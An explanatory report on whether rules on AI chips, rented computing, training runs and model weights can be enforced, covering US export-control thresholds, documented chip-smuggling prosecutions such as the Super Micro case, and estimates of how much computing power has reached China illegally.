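# Can rules on AI model weights and computing power be enforced?

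## What is being regulated, and what enforcement requires

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence partly by controlling specialised chips, the data centres that rent them out, and the trained models themselves. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, and has revised the restrictions several times. The European Union sets safety requirements for models trained with more than a specified amount of computation. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began controlling computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

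People get round all of these rules. Smugglers route chips through third countries, companies rent access abroad to chips they cannot import, and some developers publish models that anyone can download. How well a rule works despite this depends a good deal on how a model is trained and what remains afterwards.

### Training, weights and copies

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, a program feeds it text, images or other data, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer. It repeats this over an enormous body of data. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP),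 which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip), while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and advocates keeping a halt to AI development possible, but this difference in hardware is not controversial.

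Training produces a file containing the model's weights. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models total around one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. They can also train it further, usually with a small fraction of the original computation, and this can remove the developer's safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever licence comes with them. A closed model's weights stay on servers that its developer controls, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface. If the developer releases the weights or someone steals them, a closed model can become a freely circulating one in an afternoon, and there is no dependable way to reverse this.

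Chips are different because they are rival goods, meaning that capacity in use by one user is unavailable to anyone else. They are also expensive. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, gives a price of tens of thousands of dollars each, so 100,000 of them cost billions, not counting the building. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy paper that argues for regulating AI through hardware, calculates that a cluster of 20,000 H100s (the Nvidia data-centre chip used as the industry's yardstick) draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Unlike chips, published data and algorithms can be copied over a network, which the same paper calls the "copy problem". It cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

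Deleting a model is also harder than it sounds, because ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across many machines and saves intermediate versions. Even a developer that erased everything could not prove it to a suspicious outsider, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Chips still matter after a model's weights become publicly available. Serving a popular model to the public takes thousands of chips, and Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference, or running trained models, made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. A country short of chips can download an excellent model and still be unable to run it for many people at once. The shortage therefore limits a rival's mass use of AI, but it does very little to prevent harm that one determined user could cause with a single copy.

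### Why computing power

Regulators settled on computing power partly by elimination. Data and algorithms are intangible and spread easily. Talented people have civil liberties, and nobody has a good unit for measuring talent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates computing hardware "high" on four properties. It is detectable, because large clusters need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in a handful of firms. The paper rates a trained model "low" on detectability and quantifiability, and "medium" on excludability. The "medium" seems to average two different situations, since excludability is high while the weights are secret and close to nil once they are public.

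Computing power is useful to a regulator because it can be counted and because it strongly affects what a model can do. Performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computation, and the amount used for notable models grew about 350 million-fold in the thirteen years to 2023. The relation is loose, though. Some specialised systems do impressive things with little computation, and better methods keep reducing the amount that a given ability requires, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year in the estimates Barnett collects. Such a wide range suggests that the process is poorly understood.

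The supply chain, which a few companies dominate at most stages, makes officials optimistic about enforcement. Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest and Huawei a small but growing share, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. To print the finest circuit patterns, it depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine* reports a plan for at least 60 of these machines in 2026. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the high-bandwidth memory. Server makers such as Super Micro Computer in California build the chips into machines, most of which go to very large cloud and internet companies. Epoch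 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of global AI computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock equals roughly 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Analysts measure mixed stocks in these "H100-equivalents" by converting each chip according to its rated speed.

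Regulators can track new chips more easily than chips already sold, and they can learn much more about who owns chips than about how they are used. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its computers are calculating, and most large data centres do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

### Chips, rented computing, training runs and weights

A rule can take hold at four places between the factory and the finished model.

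Chip controls apply to a sale or shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, sets performance limits, and a chip above them needs a licence before it goes to a restricted buyer or country. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a computer-engineering survey, such controls assume that someone can confirm who is using a chip after the sale and notice if it is diverted through third countries, but the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

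A customer who rents computing power receives only the results of calculations, not a chip. Rental was once outside the rules because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a company selling computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 reversed this for large amounts of advanced computing that foreign data centres provide to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop circumvention of the existing chip restrictions.

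A rule on training runs regulates an event. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer holds the evidence that a run passed the threshold, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking how much compute a run used.

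Weights have the shortest history of regulation. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed export controls on the weights of certain closed models as well as on chips (Hogan Lovells, 2025). In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

These controls depend on one another. A company that cannot buy chips can try to rent them, and a company that can do neither at scale can download a model that someone else paid to train. A strict rule on one route may therefore only push companies to another, so any assessment of a single control has to consider what blocked companies do next.

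### Two aims

Arguments about whether these controls "work" often go wrong because they run together two purposes.

One purpose of these rules is to keep a rival state from gaining capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the chip rules, explicitly aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. The other purpose is to make developers meet safety duties: test a model before release, protect its weights, and refrain from training or publishing a model that is too dangerous. For this second purpose, the regulator is concerned with every developer able to build such a model, including friendly ones.

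How much leakage a control can tolerate depends heavily on which of the two purposes it serves. Denial can succeed despite some smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips or computing rented abroad. If smugglers brought in another 100,000, the Chinese share would rise by about half a percentage point, and American companies would keep an enormous lead. Epoch AI also judges that smuggling is unlikely to close the gap.

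Suppose ten developers can train a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. Nine comply with a ban on publishing it, and one posts the weights. Compliance is 90%, but anyone who wants the model can have it. A ban of this kind works only if every developer complies. Chip smuggling raises the same problem. If 100,000 of the smuggled chips were gathered into one cluster, they would reach the top of Barnett's range for a frontier training run. Half a percent of the world's computing power may therefore be enough to build a model that a safety regime exists to prevent.

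This contrast has exceptions, because how much leakage a rule can bear depends on the harm in question. Many safety duties still work when some developers don't comply. If nine developers in ten report serious incidents, the regulator still learns most of what it would have learned from all ten. Denial, meanwhile, can sometimes be defeated by a small leak, because a specialised military system may need only a modest number of chips. In that case, China's share of the world total is the wrong measure.

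The aims can also conflict. Some critics of the chip controls argue that the controls push China to build its own supply chain faster, and so use up leverage that a later safety agreement would need. Others reply that China had been working towards independence long before October 2022. The dispute matters more for safety than for denial, because a government that wants a lead can accept slowly losing leverage if the lead lasts long enough. Barnett's proposed limits on training, however, depend on knowing where nearly all new chips go for as long as the limits last.

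### What counts as enforced

A rule on the books is a long way from a rule in force. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal for a worldwide means of pausing AI training, separate the writing of rules from enforcement and from verification, and compare the three to a tax code, the withholding of tax from wages, and the audit. For the controls on chips and models, four tests capture most of what has to go right:

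1. Some party that the rule depends on is within legal reach.
2. The authorities have a way to detect a breach.
3. The penalty outweighs the gain.
4. One defector cannot undo the result.

The concentrated chip supply chain extends regulators' legal reach. A US agency cannot easily fine a data centre in Southeast Asia, but the data centre's operator wants more American chips, and its supplier is subject to US law. The agency has no supplier to act through when someone runs a downloaded model on hardware they already have.

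Smuggled AI servers are harder to detect than their size suggests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once remarked that the company's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and does not fit in a backpack, but Reuters pointed out that smugglers move servers through third countries and intermediary companies. An inspector may easily see the machine and still learn nothing from the paperwork. Detection need not be perfect, however. Ansari argues for equipment that reliably shows signs of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than equipment that is impossible to tamper with.

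A calculating offender is deterred only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, or *pF* > *G*, where *p* is the probability of detection and punishment, *F* is the offender's loss from the punishment and *G* is the gain from the breach. If the authorities catch and punish one breach in twenty, that loss must be more than twenty times the gain. Fines are seldom that large when a single shipment is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which is why prison and exclusion from future supply matter so much. A foreign government that wants the chips for its army may not weigh punishment against gain in this way at all.

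Chips and weights differ most on the last test. A customs service can seize a smuggled server after the fact, just as a tax authority can later collect arrears from an evader it missed. Even a cluster that is never found becomes less useful for leading training runs. The training compute of notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, and at that pace a cluster big enough for a leading training run could supply only a quarter of the compute needed for one a year later. Punishing someone for publishing weights may deter other publishers, but it doesn't remove the copies already downloaded, so a rule against publication has to stop weights before they are published.

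Few controls will fully pass all four tests, but a control can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every breach. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive late and in smaller lots, and may be seized on the way. If the government wants to keep a lead, a year's delay achieves a large part of its aim. If the aim is safety, delay helps only to the extent that somebody uses the time, for instance to repair software that a new model could attack. Almost any leaky rule can be defended this way, so the defence needs numbers showing how much more the buyer paid, how many months the purchase was delayed, and what the buyer would have had without the rule.

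## How restricted chips reach China

### What the rules forbid

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, including chips made outside the United States. It covers any sufficiently fast chip that is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or that is made in a factory built with such technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Making advanced chips without American tools is extremely hard, so the rule covers a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a dealer resells from Malaysia.

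A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. First, the number of operations it performed per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked with, had to be at least 4,800. For an H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the result is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Communication speed matters because the thousands of chips in a large training run have to keep passing one another their results.

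### Chips designed to fit under the limits

A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell China versions that failed one. Its A800 was an A100, the generation before the H100, with the data links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with the links slowed from 900 to 400. Neither lost any speed in the arithmetic used for AI. The sales were lawful, but they gave Chinese developers much of what the rule was meant to deny them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which came close to the leading American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

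The Bureau learned that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and rewrote the limits in October 2023. The new rule dropped the communication condition and used two measures:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die (the piece of silicon) in square millimetres

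TPP is essentially the 2022 speed measure under a new name, since one multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. A chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a licence however slow its links. The density measure addresses a different workaround, buying many small, efficient chips and wiring them together. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 therefore needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. The rule also set up a second tier, with a lighter procedure for some sales, for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

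Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. It falls below the second tier's thresholds by roughly 1% on TPP and 9% on density. Nvidia gave it a large, fast memory and full-speed links, neither of which counted toward the 2023 rule's thresholds. These features help more with running models than with training them.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
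|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No, until a letter to Nvidia in April 2025 |

The April 2025 letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. The Bureau had taken a year to restrict the first redesign and about eighteen months to restrict the second. But the administration allowed H20 sales again within months, and in December 2025 President Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the relaxation shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled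 chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. That reduction, by a factor of about 6.7, matches the ratio of an H200's rated speed to an H20's.

### Middlemen, front companies and universities

The October 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. Since then, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore has needed a licence for an H100. An independent Singaporean or Malaysian firm did not need one, at least until late 2026, when, according to GZERO Media, Washington introduced licensing for several Southeast Asian countries. Most smuggling schemes therefore rely on lying about who will finally use the chips.

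In the simplest version, a company in a permitted country buys the chips and resells them. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. The group also questions who really owns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

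The front company can also be American. In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged four people over an alleged scheme that used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that Janford never handled a property deal, and that it bought chips from an Alabama electronics firm and sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

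Inside China the trade is fairly open, because Chinese law does not forbid it. C4ADS found government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Small suppliers without evident credentials delivered the chips as part of multimillion-dollar contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The average price was about $30,000 a chip, which is ordinary for this kind of hardware. This suggests that the buyers paid little extra for the smugglers' risk, but the evidence is weak because the average covers different models.

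C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and it says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Even so, the sums are far smaller than those in the criminal cases. A buyer of several thousand chips has good reason to avoid leaving the kind of procurement record that a laboratory leaves when it buys a dozen.

### Chips made under another customer's name

One route is to have another company order the chips from a foundry, rather than to smuggle finished goods. A foundry such as TSMC fabricates dies from a chip designer's design, and another firm may then assemble several dies and some memory into a single package. Huawei cannot order advanced chips from TSMC because it has been on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled items, since 2019. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to identify who made them,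 found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported, citing government sources, that more than two million such dies had reached Huawei.

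The Bureau of Industry and Security explains how TSMC could fabricate a chip without knowing what it was for. Its 2023 guidance told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but some chips with fewer transistors still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company combine it with others afterwards. Contracts might forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to determine from that file anyway, so the foundry relied mostly on what the customer told it.

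In January 2025 the Bureau reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must now treat an advanced logic chip as restricted unless its designer is approved or authorised, or the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. This rule is sounder than the earlier guidance because it relies on facts that the regulated companies can establish themselves. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and a packager can count the dies. The rule also depends on there being very few foundries to watch.

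### The Super Micro prosecution

The largest case involves complete servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* calls Super Micro only "the U.S. Manufacturer" and the buyer "Company-1", based in Southeast Asia. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand.

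According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at Company-1 what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 and the defendants allegedly supplied false papers showing Company-1 as the final user, so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve the sales.

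Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Press reports often treat one or the other figure as the amount smuggled, but the total for the two years must lie between them, and the Department's summary does not give it. The rush of shipments in spring 2025 ended at about the time the AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licence requirements, was due to take effect on 15 May. The timing may be a coincidence, but a smuggler who expected the rule would have had good reason to ship servers before that date.

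When Super Micro's auditors came to a rented warehouse in August 2025 to see the servers, it allegedly held thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of machines already in China. The conspirators later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates these preparations to December 2025 and says Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer at the inspection.

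Officials told Bloomberg that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed to run the servers it bought, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. A rough calculation supports the 100-megawatt figure. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a California indictment that cites an order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or some $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 71,000 chips. Since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, 71,000 would draw nearly 90, and cooling would bring the total to around 100. Newer chips cost more and use more power, so this estimate is only approximate, but anyone who had seen the orders could have made it.

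Nvidia rejects the criticism. "A startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America," a spokesperson said, and the company argues that a young firm can borrow against its servers to pay for things such as data-centre space. This argument has some force at the start of a project, when a company may well order servers before it has leased a building. It gets weaker with each delivery, because chips lose value quickly and earn their owner nothing in a warehouse. Nvidia also says that Huawei's progress leaves Chinese buyers with no need to smuggle, but some buyers in China evidently kept paying for smuggled servers.

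Two weeks after the first indictment, prosecutors charged three more people with conspiring to send servers from a California company to China through Thailand. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the three had failed its checks and that it had supplied them with no chips.

In the main case, Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, covering conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. His plea does not establish how much equipment reached China or what anyone else at Super Micro knew. *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is a fugitive, and the Chinese internet company Alibaba denies having received the servers. Liaw's trial was scheduled for 2 November 2026.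 *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it was postponed to March 2027, but no official source has confirmed this.

Super Micro is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three men, and denies knowing about the scheme. Singapore is also investigating. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* quotes Singapore's home affairs ministry as complaining in November 2026 that the company had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

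### Texas, Taiwan and California

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, produced what prosecutors called the first conviction for diverting AI chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texan company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that investigators kept roughly $100 million more from leaving the country.

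Hao Global had been inactive for a decade when it began placing orders from a vacant office suite with a supplier in North Carolina. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China paid for the orders. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, but the claims against them had not been proven when the operation became public. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", at American warehouses. An undercover agent watched them do it in New Jersey in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

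Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that Trump signalled the relaxation of export controls on the H200, one of the two chips Hsu had smuggled, on the same day the Justice Department announced the operation. Prosecutors can still charge smugglers with lying on shipping forms, but they will find it harder to convince a jury that the chip was too dangerous to sell to China.

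In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged eight people, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch. According to the prosecutors' account in UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, Super Micro sold 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chip to a local company, for delivery in three stages. When the original buyer could not pay, the company resold machines to two customers in mainland China. The last 56 servers were about to be shipped through Japan when customs officers demanded an export permit for strategic goods, and a forged application exposed the scheme. The other 74 match the number that GZERO Media reports were smuggled, worth about $40 million.

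The Taiwanese case closely resembles the Bangkok one. In September 2025, Super Micro and Nvidia sent staff to inspect the data centre where the servers were supposed to run. Prosecutors say the buyer passed off a price quotation as a lease, and that the rented area could not have supported 130 such machines. The Nvidia manager allegedly knew this, hid it from the company's reviewers and pressed for approval before they had finished. The charges are breach of trust and forgery. One defendant, a project manager at the data-centre company, denies guilt, saying his firm was only a landlord and customers often move their servers.

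The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses Greg Lui, owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles, of selling more than $300 million of restricted servers to the Chinese government. The charges, in an indictment dated 29 September 2026, remain allegations. Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on to China. For one $7.6 million order, a packing list shows 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

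### Where the schemes were visible

Payments were the most consistent sign. Chinese money funded Hao Global, and prosecutors allege the same of Janford Realtor, which received more than $3.89 million in transfers from China. In Taiwan, the Nvidia manager allegedly concealed that the buyer was short of funds and that the money came from mainland companies. In 2024 Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms, which have no obvious use for AI servers. A bank could see these transfers, but a seller usually sees only that its own invoice has been paid. The seller can still ask where a buyer's money came from, for example when a dormant company with a vacant office has $50 million.

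A second sign was that the buyer had nowhere to install the machines. A seller can learn more by asking for a lease and an electricity contract, and calling the landlord, than by counting boxes in a warehouse. The dummy servers in Thailand were meant to pass a check that consisted of looking at boxes. Inspectors who switched on a few machines, or asked why thousands of expensive servers were sitting in storage, would have been much harder to fool.

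Sellers did not look harder partly because they left checks to people with an interest in the sale. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them and to accept in-person inspections, but that these checks often fall to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who gain from the sale. In both server cases, prosecutors accuse insiders of deceiving their own firm's compliance staff. If they are right, the companies had left those staff dependent on information from colleagues who wanted the deal to go through.

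Authorities stopped shipments mainly at borders and warehouses, as with the 56 servers in Taiwan, 32 of Hsu's chips in Atlanta and the relabelled equipment in New Jersey. Investigations were slow once the goods had gone. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for locating chips by radio, notes that investigators in the California cases had to reconstruct the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later, without any signal from the chips.

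All these cases are schemes that investigators found, which skews the picture towards crude ones. Hao Global was easy to doubt. A middleman with an established business, clean local financing and a half-full data centre would show few of the same warning signs.

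## How much computing power gets through, and whether the controls still bind

Prosecutions show how smuggling works, but its scale has to be estimated from the part that is detected. Smuggled chips can be detected when they leave a lawful supply chain abroad or when someone sells them inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes a separate estimate from each kind of evidence and combines the two. The combined estimate is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI computing power at that time and roughly as much as Elon Musk's xAI had.

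### Chips that went missing abroad

Epoch AI began with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations, and left out attempts known to have failed. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of it. The Super Micro servers sold to a buyer in Bangkok account for 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, the Singaporean importer, accounts for 111,000. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the other 50,000 as diverted, but nobody has publicly accounted for them, and they may not have gone to China at all.

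Epoch AI therefore discounts some of the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China, and accepts that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing. It also applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, with a central value of 20%. Finally, it divides the result by 25%, its estimate of the detection rate (the share of all smuggling that has become public).

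In a rough version of the calculation, three quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth leaves about 153,000, and dividing that by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's full calculation repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random and tallies the totals, which gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

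Most of that range comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's main text gives a rate of 10% to 80%, though a note to it gives 10% to 60%. In the rough version, changing only this rate nearly reproduces the full range, from 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 10% to 190,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. The central value comes from estimates that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. These are sensible comparisons because chip smuggling also leaves invoices and bank transfers, and catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments.

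A single case can also change the estimated total substantially. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a similar estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put smuggling in 2025 at 240,000 H100-equivalents. Its author raised the figure to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment.

### Chips on sale in China

The trade is open inside China, so reporters can find sellers and ask what they have. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI estimates annual sales by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips.

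The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and about 1,600 chips per seller, or 120,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the volume per seller, which varies almost sixtyfold and is based largely on what dealers told journalists. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

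The two estimates overlap heavily, which lends each some support, although they share several press investigations. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the evidence from abroad. It acknowledges that this raises the median and narrows the range. The low end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either estimate alone. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two methods are unrelated, and an exaggerated news story could inflate both. A more cautious range would be roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

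Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running summary of its research, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but little reason to hide it from Chinese customs. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on chips, at the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. Goods in transit and misclassified shipments also produce such gaps, so this is only supporting evidence.

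### Why an earlier estimate was so much lower

The other well-known figure comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

The CNAS model simulated two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up genuine cloud companies as fronts, order large quantities of servers directly from the makers and re-export some of them. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, but CNAS calls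 these data patchy and probably unreliable.

The estimates of 140,000 and 660,000 differ mostly because they cover different periods and use different units. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, well within the CNAS range. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at 159,000 for Epoch AI and 103,000 for CNAS, because Epoch AI assumes that H100s and H200s made up 83% of that year's smuggled chips. CNAS assumed 67%, with more of the older and slower A100s.

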